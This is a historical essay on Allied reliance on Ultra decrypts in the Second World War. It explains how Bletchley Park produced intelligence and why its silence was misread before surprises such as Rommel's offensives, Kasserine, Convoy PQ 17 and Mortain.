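# Allied reliance on Ultra decrypts and the attacks they did not reveal

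## What Ultra was and why it could be silent

Ultra was the name Britain and the United States used in the Second World War for intelligence from decrypted enemy radio and teleprinter messages. The messages, most of them German, were sent in high-grade ciphers that the senders trusted. The work centred on Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire, the wartime home of Britain's codebreaking organisation, the Government Code and Cypher School. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992) dates Ultra's first real contribution to the spring of 1941 and concludes that it shortened the war but did not win it by itself. Hinsley had worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence.

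Ultra was right so often that, by several accounts, Allied commanders and their staffs came to treat a lack of warning from it as proof that no attack was coming, above all before the German offensive in the Ardennes on 16 December 1944. Whether that criticism is fair depends partly on what the lack of warning could have meant, which depends on how Bletchley produced its reports.

### The ciphers and the route of a message

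The German armed forces enciphered most of their radio messages on Enigma, a portable machine that scrambled each letter through a set of rotors and a plugboard. All stations on a network set their machines to the same key, which changed at least once a day. Bletchley gave each network's key a cover name. Red was the main air force key in 1940, and Bantam was the main Enigma key in the west in late 1944. Breaking one network's key gave no access to messages on other networks, or to messages on the same network after the key changed.

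"Fish" was Bletchley's name for the ciphers the Germans used on high-speed teleprinter links between major headquarters. Hinsley explains that most Enigma traffic passed at army level or below, whereas Fish connected armies and army groups with Berlin and so carried orders, assessments and statements of intention. Bletchley regularly read the link between Berlin and Field Marshal Kesselring in Italy from the end of May 1943. In March 1944 it broke the link to Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the commander in the west.

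Magic, the American name for decrypts of Japanese messages, added a view from outside the German forces. The Japanese ambassador in Berlin reported to Tokyo on long talks with Hitler and on a tour of the Normandy beach defences. Hilles's *The Origin and Development of 3-US* describes how the American section at Bletchley picked out militarily valuable material from diplomatic messages and sent it to Allied headquarters. The main diplomatic series ran to about fifty messages a day, of which perhaps one was worth sending on.

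Suppose that a German corps in France reports its fuel stocks to its army headquarters in the summer of 1944. A clerk enciphers the text on Enigma and an operator sends it in Morse. At an Allied intercept station, another operator hears the transmission and writes down the letters. *Procedure Used in Machine Decoding*, a June 1945 report by the 6812th Signal Security Detachment, an American unit that worked for Bletchley, puts the intake at 3,000 to 4,000 messages a day from stations in England, France, the Middle East and the fighting fronts. According to *The History of Hut 6*, the official record of the section that broke army and air force Enigma, the number of receiving sets in use grew from 200 around the end of 1941 to 600 by the summer of 1944.

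The message now goes to Hut 6, where a registration room sorts it by key. Codebreakers look for a crib, a guess at part of the original German, such as a routine opening that the same station sends every morning. They turn the crib into a "menu" for the bombes, large electromechanical machines that run through the possible settings and stop at those consistent with the guess. According to *The History of Hut 6*, the standard bombes completed 7,012 jobs in May 1943 and 20,887 in December 1944, and 79 keys were broken in one month of 1941, compared with 945 in one month of the summer or autumn of 1944. Once a bombe has found the key, a decoding room can decrypt every message intercepted on that network that day into German.

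The decrypts then went to Hut 3, the section that translated and annotated them. The head of the watch sorted the messages by urgency. A watchkeeper repaired the garbled German and translated it. A military or air adviser then added notes, using large card indexes of units and places, and drafted a signal. To conceal the signal's origin, the adviser referred to a document that "source" had seen, as if an agent had found it.

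Bletchley then enciphers the signal again and sends it by radio to a Special Liaison Unit, a small and largely British detachment at the receiving headquarters. A US Army synthesis written after the German surrender, now in the NSA's records, describes what happened next at American commands. The liaison unit made four regular deliveries a day and in most commands brought the most urgent signals over at once. They went to an officer known as the Ultra representative. About 28 of these officers served in the theatre, most of them lawyers in civilian life. The representative signed for each message, marked up his maps, and every morning briefed the commander and the few other officers with clearance, usually for 15 to 30 minutes. Afterwards he destroyed the messages or returned them for destruction.

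### Accuracy and coverage

Readers of these signals had good reason to trust them, since German officers had written them to each other. But a source can be accurate, in that most of what it reports is true, and still have poor coverage, in that it reports little of what matters.

Suppose an enemy does 500 things in a month that a commander would want to know about, and a source sends the commander 100 reports. Ninety-nine are true, each about a different one of the 500, and one is false. The source's accuracy is 99 per cent, but its coverage is 99/500, or just under 20 per cent, because it missed 401 things.

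The commander can find out the first figure easily, because prisoners, patrols and events keep confirming the reports. He would need the full list of 500 to find out the second, and he gets that list only after the event, if at all. As more reports are confirmed, he therefore trusts them more but learns nothing about the 401. The average may also mislead him. If all 99 true reports concern the enemy air force, his coverage of the army is zero. Ultra had this imbalance at first. Hinsley notes that until the summer of 1941, the Enigma decrypts available for the fighting in Africa all came from air force keys.

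Coverage could also be very high. Before the Normandy landings the Allies counted 58 German divisions in the west, and Hinsley finds the estimate right on number, identity and location in all but two items of operational importance. Both concerned divisions in the area where the troops came ashore. Ultra had shown that the 21st Panzer Division was in the Caen area, but neither Ultra nor any other source gave its exact position. Hinsley regards this gap as decisive in the failure to take Caen on the first or second day. The 352nd Infantry Division was on the coast, where the Allies did not expect it, and Hinsley says that it delayed the break-out from Omaha and Gold beaches.

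The naval historian Jürgen Rohwer said in a 1976 talk that the Allies knew "only something", and even that only part of the time. Deutsch quotes the talk in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*.

### The causes of silence

Ultra could be silent because the Germans had not used radio. A headquarters with a telephone or teleprinter cable did not need it, a courier could carry the most sensitive orders, and a commander could forbid his units to transmit. Hinsley points out that until the end of 1943 Ultra could not show how strongly Germany would hold France, because the forces there were still using landlines. In January 1944 the planners doubled the length of the invasion front on evidence from agents, resistance movements, captured documents and air photographs. Radio silence deprived Ultra of messages for shorter periods. Bletchley's traffic analysts, who studied who signalled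 to whom, when and how much without reading the messages, recorded one such silence on 13 October 1944, which the Germans ordered for the transfer of a panzer army headquarters. *Records and Memory* (siginthistorian, 2025), an article by a former historian of GCHQ, Bletchley's successor, reprints part of *The Sixta History*, which the analysts wrote in the summer of 1945 and which includes this record.

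The Allies could miss even messages sent by radio. Deutsch mentions the thousands of messages on the air every day and the limited range of signals that the Germans had tailored to internal use. Even 600 receiving sets could not cover every frequency at every hour.

Sometimes the station took the message down but Hut 6 could not break the key. This happened during the invasion in June 1944. Rundstedt's Fish link had temporarily become unreadable, and Bletchley did not read the new army Enigma keys regularly until 17 June. As a result, according to Hinsley, there was no Ultra about the German army during the first 48 hours of the invasion. Air force keys filled part of the gap in the following days. Low traffic also made keys harder to break because it gave the codebreakers less to work with. *The Sixta History* reports that Hut 6 broke Bantam only three times in November 1944 because of the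 small volume of messages. A German order to use radio less could therefore also prevent the Allies from reading the messages that units still sent.

A break could also come too late. Deutsch cites a message that the Allies intercepted on 26 October 1939 but whose setting they did not solve until 17 January 1940. By 1942 the delays were usually much shorter, but long ones could recur during a battle. Until partway through the fighting at Gazala in Libya, which began in late May of that year, Bletchley was reading the army Enigma at least a week late, so the decrypts were useful for the card indexes but of little use to a general.

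Finally, Bletchley might read a message in time but not send it to a particular headquarters. Hut 3 chose who received what. German estimates of Allied strength and intentions, for example, usually went no lower than army groups, and the NSA synthesis describes a "chronic hunger" at the armies and tactical air commands for news of other fronts. Some representatives were content with the summaries that army group passed down, but another thought he would have served his general better with the wider picture. The link could also cause delay. Army headquarters had to use one-time pads, which were safer than cipher machines but so laborious that a machine station with the same staff could handle at least three times the traffic. One liaison officer recalled having to hold up important items for corrections that a machine would have made unnecessary.

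In all these cases the headquarters received no signal, just as when the enemy was doing nothing. A representative could notice that the daily bundle had become thinner, but he could not tell from it why.

People at Bletchley could often tell why Ultra was silent. The traffic analysts saw when a network stopped transmitting, Hut 6 knew which keys it had failed to break, and Hut 3 knew what it had held back. *The Sixta History* concluded after the war that the intelligence staffs who advise commands should know of any gaps in radio activity or codebreaking that might make their information incomplete. This suggests that the staffs had not routinely been told of such gaps.

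### Who judged what the messages meant

Hut 3 was supposed to explain decrypts, not draw conclusions from them. Ralph Bennett, who drafted signals there and later wrote a history of them, says in a passage reproduced by siginthistorian that the section had to "elucidate each item", while the command staffs and the service ministries in London were responsible for assessing all the items together. The September 1943 agreement that let the Americans select decrypts for Washington divided the work the same way. According to Hilles, any comment that went beyond the purely factual was the responsibility of the ministry concerned.

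This rule was sound because a command had its own prisoners, patrols, agents and air photographs, while Hut 3 mostly had decrypts. The NSA synthesis collects the views of American representatives, only one of whom objected to the rule. The representatives had smaller complaints about Hut 3, such as that a signal might contain a map reference without making clear whether it came from the German text or was an adviser's guess, so the reader did not know how far to trust it.

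The rule worked well for messages that existed, but a message that never arrived was not an item, and nobody in Hut 3 had the task of explaining it. The commands were responsible for judging the whole, but they did not know enough about networks and keys to tell what kind of silence they were facing. Neil Webster, a traffic analyst, wrote some forty years later that Peter Calvocoressi, the head of Hut 3's air section, had told him that the Hut was shy of going beyond amending and explaining German messages. This is one man's memory, and Calvocoressi's own book gives a different account of the episode that prompted the conversation. siginthistorian warns against relying on such recollections but agrees that neither the ministries nor the commands particularly welcomed interpretation from Bletchley.

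Secrecy made comparison even harder. Inside Bletchley, siginthistorian argues, the need-to-know rule kept analysts from fully understanding the material they received from the previous stage, and traffic analysts had less prestige than codebreakers. In the field, most intelligence officers never saw Ultra. The representatives often found that the wrong people had clearance. They most often asked to extend it to the chief target officer, the head of the order of battle section (which tracked enemy units) and the chief of signals intelligence, because they thought these men could best combine Ultra with other intelligence. Corps staffs, one level below an army, had to rely on summaries from which the representative had quietly removed whatever Ultra showed to be false.

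The comparison therefore fell largely to one overworked officer. General Marshall's letter of March 1944, which set up the American system, instructed the representatives to help combine Ultra with other intelligence. One representative described how easy it was to make the mistake of losing touch with what the other sources were producing, or of believing that "Ultra will provide all needed intelligence". The British had each command's regular intelligence staff handle the material instead of a separate custodian. The American synthesis leaves open which system was better.

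A case from Normandy shows how someone with access to Ultra could use it to check other intelligence. A captured German pilot said that his unit flew from a field near Essay. The intelligence officer who received the report had no access to Ultra, knew of an airfield at Lessay, and recommended bombing it at once. The Ultra representative at the tactical air command remembered one decrypt that placed a fighter group at Essay and nearby Lonrai, and another that showed Lessay had been ploughed up. He had the attack called off and aircraft sent to photograph the area the prisoner had described. The photographs showed both fields, and a third at Barville that no decrypt had mentioned.

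## Early surprises in Africa and gaps at sea, 1941 to 1943

Ultra's first damaging failure came in the spring of 1941, just as British commanders were starting to benefit from it. In February the British had defeated an Italian army in Libya, and Germany sent General Erwin Rommel with an armoured force to prevent a complete Italian collapse. His opponent, General Archibald Wavell, the British commander-in-chief in the Middle East, was already receiving Ultra.

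### Rommel's first offensive, spring 1941

According to Deutsch, Wavell knew from Ultra that Rommel had orders not to make any offensive move before May. Rommel attacked in March and had reached the Egyptian frontier by mid-April.

The order was authentic and Bletchley had read it correctly, but the British mistook it for a forecast of what Rommel would do. Whether an order is carried out depends on the man who receives it, and the British had no experience yet of how Rommel treated instructions he disliked. Deutsch, in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, calls this the error of "habitually mistaking word for deed". He adds that Rommel sometimes went back on his own official statements of intention when he had a better idea, so a decrypt of Rommel's own plans would not have been safe to rely on either.

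Other decrypts might have corrected the impression, such as reports from tank units that they were moving forward or drawing extra fuel. But in Africa Bletchley could still read only air force Enigma, and Hinsley notes that the Italian service ciphers had all become unreadable too. Wavell therefore had a genuine document according to which no attack would come before May, and very little from the units that would have to prepare one. The lack of contrary reports was almost no evidence against an early attack, because Bletchley could not have read most of the messages that would have contained them.

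Historians disagree about whether commanders in 1941 trusted Ultra too little. Ralph Bennett, a former Hut 3 officer, argued in *Ultra and Mediterranean Strategy 1941-1945* that generals paid little attention to it because the cover story attributed it to a secret agent, and generals distrusted agents. The book's reviewer in the London Review of Books disagrees. Apart from the first campaigns of 1940 and a few possible exceptions, he writes, everyone who received Ultra was told fully what it was, and its real limit in Africa before 1942 was the scarcity of German army decrypts. Rommel's first offensive fits the reviewer's explanation better. If Deutsch is right about the order, the British believed the decrypt, and a more sceptical headquarters might have been better prepared in March.

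Deutsch writes that the surprise briefly shook British faith in Ultra. The British had to wonder whether the Germans had discovered the codebreaking and were planting false messages. In fact a general had disobeyed orders, which was much less alarming and left Ultra's reputation intact. Readers of Ultra gradually learned to allow for the character of the person behind a message. Deutsch's examples are Hermann Göring, who would never understate what his air force could do, and Rommel, who would never exaggerate his resources.

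### Rommel's second offensive, January 1942

Coverage improved a great deal in the second half of 1941. At the end of June Bletchley broke an Italian machine cipher used for messages about Mediterranean shipping. According to Hinsley, it yielded 600 decrypts in July 1941 and 4,000 in July 1942. From mid-September until about the end of November, Bletchley also read the army Enigma keys used within Rommel's army and between North Africa, Rome and Berlin. British forces used the shipping decrypts to find and sink Rommel's supply ships. When the Eighth Army attacked in November it had, for the first time, Ultra about the state and movements of Rommel's formations. During the offensive, losses of supply ships rose from 20 to 50 per cent of those that sailed, and by the end of the year Rommel had retreated to El Agheila, deep in Libya.

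In early December 1941 Bletchley became unable to decrypt messages sent in the German army's Enigma keys. On 21 January 1942 Rommel attacked again, surprised the British and pushed them back to Gazala, west of Tobruk, by 6 February.

Ultra still provided prompt decrypts about Italian shipping in those weeks, so a headquarters in Cairo received accurate reports every day. But it had lost the decrypts about Rommel's army, and its last good view of that army showed it short of supplies and in retreat. That view was quickly going out of date. Germany had sent more aircraft and some U-boats to the Mediterranean to protect the supply route, and these neutralised Malta, the island from which the British attacked the convoys. The shipping decrypts still showed when ships would sail, but the British could no longer sink them at the same rate. An estimate of Rommel's strength in January based on evidence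 from November would therefore have been too low.

Historians often say that Rommel hid his January plan even from his German and Italian superiors. If so, reading the link between Africa and Rome might not have helped much, because the messages would not have contained the plan. It might even have made things worse, as in 1941, by supplying genuine reports that mentioned no attack. Reading the keys used within Rommel's army might have revealed more, since the divisions had to know the plan to carry it out, and some of their orders and supply returns would probably have gone by radio.

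Hinsley attributes the surprise to the lost key and to Rommel's field intelligence, which was better than that of the British. His explanation does not include the hidden plan. From January to June 1942 the Germans also read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, which gave them a high-grade source of their own.

Bletchley recovered one of the army keys in mid-April. The decrypts gave a month's notice that Rommel would attack again towards the end of May, but nothing about his operational plan or the regrouping that might have revealed it. The British lost the battle of Gazala, and with it Tobruk. During that battle the delays in reading army Enigma fell to about 24 hours and stayed there. In August Ultra supplied both the approximate date and the exact plan of Rommel's next offensive, which he abandoned after two days. General Claude Auchinleck, who had replaced Wavell, thought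 that without Ultra Rommel would certainly have reached Cairo. By the autumn of 1942, a commander in Africa therefore had good reason to expect Ultra to show him when and where an attack would come.

### Kasserine, February 1943

In November 1942 American and British forces landed in Morocco and Algeria and advanced east into Tunisia. Germany ferried in an army under General Hans-Jürgen von Arnim to stop them, while Rommel retreated from Libya into southern Tunisia. By early February 1943 the two sides faced each other along the Eastern Dorsal, a mountain chain between the coastal plain and the interior. The American II Corps, under Major General Lloyd Fredendall, held the southern part of the Allied front. Fredendall answered to General Kenneth Anderson of the British First Army, and Anderson to General Dwight Eisenhower at Allied Force Headquarters in Algiers. Eisenhower's chief of intelligence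 (G-2) was a British officer, Brigadier Eric Mockler-Ferryman.

Mockler-Ferryman relied heavily on Ultra, partly because after the landings it had quickly revealed the German seizure of airfields near Tunis and Bizerte and the arrival of new units and commanders. The sources normally used to check Ultra were weak. The First Army's main station for intercepting low-level German field signals was about 150 miles behind the front, and mountains interfered with reception. In January the Germans also made their field codes harder to break. The headquarters' weekly summaries described enemy intentions with a confidence that came from Ultra, but they never mentioned Ultra, so officers without clearance could not examine the grounds for that confidence.

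Ultra provided less intelligence in Tunisia than it had in Egypt. Hinsley says Bletchley soon broke the new key used between the German army in Tunisia and Rome, but read the messages with considerable delay. It did not read the army's internal key until February, and then only irregularly.

The decrypts available in the weeks before the attack gave conflicting indications of where it would come. On 24 January Field Marshal Kesselring's headquarters had ordered von Arnim to avoid large offensives in the north that would tie down his reserves. The order also provided for a mobile force in the south to strike towards the Allied supply base at Tebessa. Later evidence suggested a push further north, in the valley west of Kairouan, with a supporting attack from the pass at Faid. By 13 February the Allies expected an offensive very soon, but they were unsure how strong it would be and whether the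 main attack would come from Kairouan or Faid.

Mockler-Ferryman concluded from the decrypts that the real attack would come in the north and that any move at Faid would be a feint. Anderson agreed and held back about half of the American 1st Armored Division to meet the northern attack. In *The Battle of Kasserine Pass*, a monograph from the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, Evans (2016) says that Anderson took Ultra as confirmation of what he already believed. Fredendall, who had no access to Ultra, expected the attack in the south but could not persuade Anderson.

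At first light on 14 February German armour came through the pass at Faid. By dark it had driven the Americans out of the village of Sidi bou Zid and cut off the troops on the nearby hills. In his daily report Colonel B. A. Dickson, the intelligence officer of II Corps, still reasoned that the 10th Panzer Division "does not seem to have moved south" and that the tanks must therefore belong to other units. The Allies expected that division to lead an attack in the north. Dickson had no report of its moving, and he counted that as evidence that it had stayed. But prisoners taken that day came from its infantry and artillery. On 19 February Rommel attacked the Kasserine Pass, further west, and broke through. He withdrew on the night of 22 February as Allied resistance stiffened.

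Even a perfect reading of the messages available on 13 February might not have given the right answer. The Axis command changed its plan on 11 February, and on 14 February, as the attack began, Bletchley deciphered a message that revealed the change. The Germans also had not agreed on their aim. Rommel wanted to drive on Tebessa, von Arnim wanted to enlarge the northern bridgehead, and each needed the 10th Panzer Division. The attacks of 14 February were meant only to push the Allies off the Eastern Dorsal and out of the oasis town of Gafsa. Kesselring and the Italian high command decided on the thrust through Kasserine several days later, after the early successes, so no source could have reported that decision on 13 February.

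The strongest evidence that Ultra was to blame is an unpublished part of the diary that Captain Harry Butcher kept for Eisenhower at the time. It attributes the defeat to "a misinterpretation of radio messages we regularly intercept from the enemy". It also records Eisenhower's view that Mockler-Ferryman had relied too much on one source. Eisenhower wanted "a G-2 who is never satisfied with his information" and who would also use spies and reconnaissance. He replaced Mockler-Ferryman with Brigadier Kenneth Strong, who was again his chief of intelligence when the Germans attacked in the Ardennes.

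According to the diary, Mockler-Ferryman misread the messages and gave them too much weight against other evidence. The first charge is hard to dispute, since he expected the main attack in the wrong place. The second is less clear. Air reconnaissance, the diary says, had plainly shown tanks and troops massing near Sidi bou Zid, which should have shaken his confidence. But it had missed considerable further forces that the Germans had hidden, so the photographs alone did not show that this was the main attack. Eisenhower's headquarters also had an interest in attributing the surprise to a problem that removing one staff officer would fix.

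Later writers disagree about how much Ultra was to blame. Evans calls the misinterpretation of Ultra a major factor in the surprise, but he also describes an armoured division at the end of a tenuous supply line, with replacements in its reconnaissance battalion who had never fired a rifle. Hinsley says in his lecture that Ultra had little influence on the fighting on the Tunisian fronts outside Rommel's own sector, and that other sources were performing poorly there too. The London Review of Books reviewer doubts that anyone will settle how much of the Kasserine setback came from inexperience and how much from error. Only the misplaced reserve can be traced directly to the forecast. Anderson held half an armoured division for an attack that never came while the other half fought alone.

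Kasserine is therefore good evidence that a headquarters could trust its reading of Ultra too much, but weaker evidence that anyone took a lack of warning in the decrypts to mean they were safe. The Allies expected an attack, and were misled by decrypts they had received.

The failure at Kasserine did not discredit Ultra for long. During the same battle, decrypts showed that the Axis command had directed Rommel north towards Le Kef, and the Allies sent reinforcements to Thala, on that road, where they stopped him. Two weeks later he attacked the Eighth Army at Medenine, in the south. Deutsch says the details of his plan reached General Bernard Montgomery the evening before, at about the same time as they reached Kesselring. Rommel lost about a quarter of his tanks and broke off the attack. Hinsley thinks Montgomery had adequate warning from other sources as well. Even so, officers who had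 seen Ultra succeed again so soon could reasonably blame the earlier failure on how the decrypts had been interpreted rather than on the decrypts themselves.

### The Atlantic U-boat key, 1942

At sea the Admiralty depended on Ultra as much as any army headquarters did, and in 1942 it lost its most important key for about ten months. The German navy had made its Enigma harder to break than the army's or air force's. Its operators chose the machine's three rotors from a set of eight, while the other services chose from five. In May 1941 the British captured code books and lists of daily settings from the German weather ship *München* and the submarine *U-110*. Deutsch says that for two months these allowed Bletchley to read all the German navy's radio traffic with its ships at sea. When the lists ran out in August, codebreakers had to work out each setting, and a solution that took a week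 was probably useless.

According to Hinsley, Bletchley read naval Enigma with little delay from June 1941 until the end of January 1942. The decrypts showed where the U-boats were waiting in time for the Admiralty to route convoys around them. U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June 1941, and 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year. Hinsley cites a calculation that rerouting saved about 350 ships, after allowing for the growing number of U-boats at sea.

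The Atlantic U-boats then changed to a new key with a fourth rotor, which Bletchley called Shark and could not read until December 1942.

The Admiralty could tell that U-boats were still at sea when the decrypts for one network stopped abruptly, because the submarines were still transmitting. Several intercept stations together could take bearings on a transmission and work out roughly where it came from. The Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre, which combined decrypts with every other kind of naval intelligence, could also use traffic analysis. Deutsch points out that the Admiralty had relied mostly on direction finding and traffic analysis before 1941, and that it still relied partly on them even when Ultra was at its best.

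To route a convoy, the Admiralty needed to know where headquarters had ordered the U-boats to go next. Bearings could show only roughly where a U-boat had been when it last reported. For much of 1942 the U-boats were concentrated off the American coast. When they returned to the North Atlantic convoy routes in the autumn, losses there rose steeply. Bletchley broke Shark in December, and sinkings fell sharply until the end of February 1943, although the number of U-boats on patrol was still growing.

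The Admiralty knew about the gap, so it was not falsely reassured, but it still lacked the missing information. Breaking the key again did not guarantee safety either. In March 1943 the Admiralty had the intelligence, but there were now too many U-boats to route convoys around, so losses came close to the level that would have disrupted Britain's supply line.

Bletchley also knew about the loss of army Enigma in Africa in December 1941, but an army headquarters saw only that fewer signals were arriving from Hut 3, whereas the Operational Intelligence Centre dealt with one service and a small number of keys. The Admiralty also never used the cover story that the intelligence came from a secret agent, so its officers knew they were reading decrypts and could ask which key had failed.

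### Convoy PQ 17, July 1942

The German surface ships in Norway used another naval key, which Bletchley could still read during the Shark blackout, though with interruptions. One interruption came during the passage of convoy PQ 17, which left Iceland for northern Russia on 27 June 1942. *The Destruction of Convoy PQ17* (Vego, 2016) lists 36 merchant ships carrying 594 tanks, 297 aircraft and more than 4,000 vehicles. Six destroyers led the close escort, four cruisers sailed near the convoy, and a battle fleet under Admiral John Tovey stayed further off.

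The Admiralty's greatest fear was the battleship *Tirpitz*. Germany planned to assemble her and three other heavy ships in northern Norway to attack the convoy. Decrypts showed that *Tirpitz* had left Trondheim and that the group from Narvik had moved to Altafjord, near the northern tip of Norway and within reach of the convoy's route. Bad weather kept British aircraft from checking the harbours. On the afternoon of 4 July Bletchley judged it "tolerably certain" that two of the other ships, *Admiral Scheer* and *Lützow*, had been in Altafjord since the previous day. Bletchley was wrong about *Lützow*, which had run aground on the way and taken no further part. As far as the Admiralty could tell, all four ships might already have been at sea.

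Admiral Dudley Pound, the First Sea Lord and professional head of the navy, went to the Operational Intelligence Centre to find out. War History Online's *A World War Two Disaster For The Allies*, a popular account, says that an interruption in Ultra had left the officers there unable to track the battleship's movements, and that Lieutenant-Commander Norman Denning tried to talk Pound out of scattering Convoy PQ 17. It dates the visit to 3 July, but the order to scatter went out on the evening of 4 July. Much of what historians say about the conversation depends on memory. Denning's typescript on the convoy, in the National Maritime Museum's *Essays on naval intelligence and Convoy PQ 17*, dates from around 1979.

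As historians usually tell it, Denning argued that the absence of certain signals suggested *Tirpitz* had not sailed. If she had, the Germans should have warned their U-boats that friendly warships were coming, but no decrypt contained such a warning. Nor had any of the Allied submarines waiting off northern Norway reported seeing her. Pound asked whether Denning could assure him that she was still at anchor, and Denning could not give that assurance.

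The German orders that Vego describes show why the argument was good. The plan would have brought the heavy ships into waters where U-boats were already hunting. The U-boats had instructions to attack large warships only after positively identifying them as hostile, and to leave warships alone when visibility was poor. They would have needed to know that their own battleship was at sea, and only radio could reach a U-boat on patrol. The headquarters of the admiral commanding in the Arctic was to repeat messages to them for this purpose. *Tirpitz* could receive her sailing order in harbour by telephone or teleprinter cable, so the lack of an intercepted order did not show that she was still there, but the lack of a radio warning to the U-boats was evidence that she had not sailed.

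The absence of a signal counted as evidence only for the hours whose traffic Bletchley had read. Settings for the naval key covered periods that began at noon, and until codebreakers had solved the current period, the Germans could have sent a warning without anyone in London knowing. The lack of a signal early on 4 July was therefore weak evidence about a ship that might have sailed in the afternoon. Denning's case was strongest just after a batch of decrypts came in and weakened every hour until the next.

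*Tirpitz* was in fact in Altafjord. Vego reports that early in the evening of 4 July the German naval command in the north had its ships there at three hours' readiness. The command was still waiting for permission to attack, because Hitler would not risk the ships while a British aircraft carrier might be near. Pound ordered the convoy to scatter, against the advice of almost all his staff, and at 22:15 the merchant ships broke formation and each went on alone. *Tirpitz* sailed the next day but turned back that evening. Aircraft and U-boats sank 22 of the 36 merchant ships and one of the three rescue ships.

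Pound's reasoning was understandable. He could not know where the battleship *Tirpitz* was, and he believed that if she reached the convoy she would destroy every merchant ship and escort. In the open Atlantic, a convoy that scattered before a powerful warship had a good chance of saving most of its ships, as one had done in 1940. But PQ 17 had the Arctic ice to the north and German airfields to the south, and aircraft and U-boats were already attacking it. Scattering was therefore very dangerous whether or not *Tirpitz* came. Two hours earlier, about 23 torpedo bombers had attacked the convoy while it was still in formation and sunk two ships, which Vego considers a remarkably good result for the convoy.

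The Admiralty could also have turned the convoy back temporarily while it waited for better information, as its instructions of 27 June allowed. Tovey had proposed making a delay of 12 to 18 hours a routine part of the plan, to draw the German ships further west, but the Admiralty had refused. A temporary turn on 4 July would have left the convoy under air and submarine attack but kept its escort together while Bletchley worked on the next batch of messages. Pound seems to have wanted proof that the battleship was in harbour, which missing signals could not provide. Even without proof, he could have seen that she was probably not at sea, and that an irreversible order was the worst one to give while more decrypts were on their way.

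Four months later the Allies did rely on silence, when they sent their convoys towards North Africa for the landings of November 1942. German, Italian and Vichy French signals contained no sign that anyone had recognised the plan. Deutsch says that Ultra's silence could at times be "as eloquent" as its detailed reports, because it showed that an Allied deception was working. The silence was better evidence about the German air force than about the Atlantic U-boats. Bletchley was reading air force keys and would probably have seen a reaction if reconnaissance aircraft had found the ships. It was not yet reading Shark, so a U-boat could have reported them without the Allies learning of it from a decrypt. The planners also had direct evidence about German reconnaissance. Kesselring had kept asking for more long-range aircraft, and decrypts showed that the Germans were sending him some from Norway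 and Bordeaux. The planners chose routes that the aircraft left on the Atlantic coast were unlikely to cover, and German aircraft did not find the convoys until the ships approached Gibraltar.

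## How field commands came to depend on Ultra in the summer of 1944

Most of the American headquarters that fought in France in 1944 had little experience of Ultra. Lieutenant Colonel Adolph Rosengarten, the Ultra representative at the First Army, joined it in Bristol three weeks before the invasion of 6 June. The rules that came with Ultra encouraged commanders to trust it. *American Signal Intelligence in Northwest Africa and Western Europe* (Howe, 2010) reprints the British security regulations that the US War Department accepted in May 1943, which state that Ultra "can be regarded as reliable and action can be taken on it". The rest of that sentence concerns secrecy and does not mention what Ultra might miss.

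### Normandy in June and July

The most damaging gap in pre-invasion intelligence for the Americans was the position of the 352nd Infantry Division. Part of it was manning the defences above Omaha beach, but Allied intelligence had placed the division inland, around Saint-Lô, and expected a weaker coastal division to hold the beaches. Hinsley describes the 352nd as a good-quality, partly mobile field division. Its move to the coast was short, and troops in fixed positions could use the telephone, so it may have sent few radio messages for Bletchley to read.

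The First Army's troops landed at Omaha, where Ultra had missed a German division. This apparently did little to change Rosengarten's opinion of Ultra. In May 1945 he wrote of the planning, "We knew what we would meet and that our cover plan was working." That was true for nearly every German division in the west.

Ultra provided no intelligence on the German army in the first 48 hours of the invasion, but two successes soon followed. On 10 June decrypts of German air force signals revealed the location of the headquarters of Panzer Group West, which controlled the German armoured reserve, and Allied aircraft destroyed it the same day. Hinsley thinks this ended German hopes of splitting the beachhead with a concentrated counter-attack. On 12 June the US First Army learned from a decrypt that the Germans would attack south-west of Carentan, and repulsed the attack.

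In July the Germans moved the Panzer Lehr Division from the British sector to the American one, their first such transfer of armour in the campaign. World War 2 In Review's *ULTRA and the Allied Breakout in Normandy* credits Ultra with at least 36 hours' warning of the move. The division was ordered to attack at dusk on 10 July, but something delayed the attack until the small hours of the 11th. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the First Army, had received the signal announcing it four or five hours earlier. The attack failed badly. Ultra's success that night was partly luck, because the signal would probably have arrived after the fighting began if the Germans had kept to their timetable.

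### The warning before Mortain

At the end of July the Americans broke out of Normandy through the coastal town of Avranches, and General George Patton's Third Army drove through the gap. Bradley took command of the 12th Army Group, which controlled both American armies. On 2 August Hitler ordered Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, his commander in the west, to close the gap. According to *The Mortain Counterattack*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, the original aim was to retake Avranches and restore a continuous defensive line. The Germans attacked around Mortain, about 20 miles east of Avranches, shortly after midnight on 7 August.

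Military History Now's *Ultra and Overlord* (2019) dates the first decrypts about the German concentration to the first week of August. Requests for air support provided more exact evidence. Lippman, writing for Warfare History Network, describes a request for fighters and another message saying that the 2nd SS Panzer Division would drive towards Mortain at 8.30 p.m. The division wanted bombers to suppress the American artillery first. Bletchley warned Bradley as soon as it had decrypted the message. By 4 a.m. on 7 August, Bradley and his senior commanders had a complete picture of the attack, but the defenders were already fighting it.

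Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Richard Overy wrote in *Why the Allies Won* that decrypts revealed the time of the attack and that Bradley was able to place troops in strongly fortified areas in its path. Chris Intel Corner (2013), a blog that quotes the passage, calls this forewarning a myth. World War 2 In Review, which relies almost entirely on the Ultra signals, says that the Allied command knew Hitler's plans almost as soon as his own generals did. Many of the signals went out to the field within three or four hours of the original German message.

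These accounts conflict less if one asks who received the warning. Ultra gave the generals useful notice that a counter-attack was coming, but it gave the troops at Mortain almost none. The time on a signal shows when Bletchley sent it to a senior headquarters, not when a rifle company heard about it. An army group that knows armour is gathering can keep divisions within reach and arrange air support without knowing the hour of the attack, but the men in the line need to know the hour. The 30th Infantry Division had taken over the positions at Mortain only on 6 August, which fits poorly with Overy's description of fortified areas. The Germans cut off about 700 of its men on a hill outside the town, and more than 300 of them became casualties.

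The episode still greatly improved Ultra's standing at headquarters. Captain George Church, who became the Third Army's Ultra representative in March 1945, learned how the work had begun from his predecessor and the liaison unit. At first the representative had passed Ultra only to the G-2. The staff seem to have recognized Ultra's value after the German attack towards Avranches, and the army then started a special Ultra briefing every morning.

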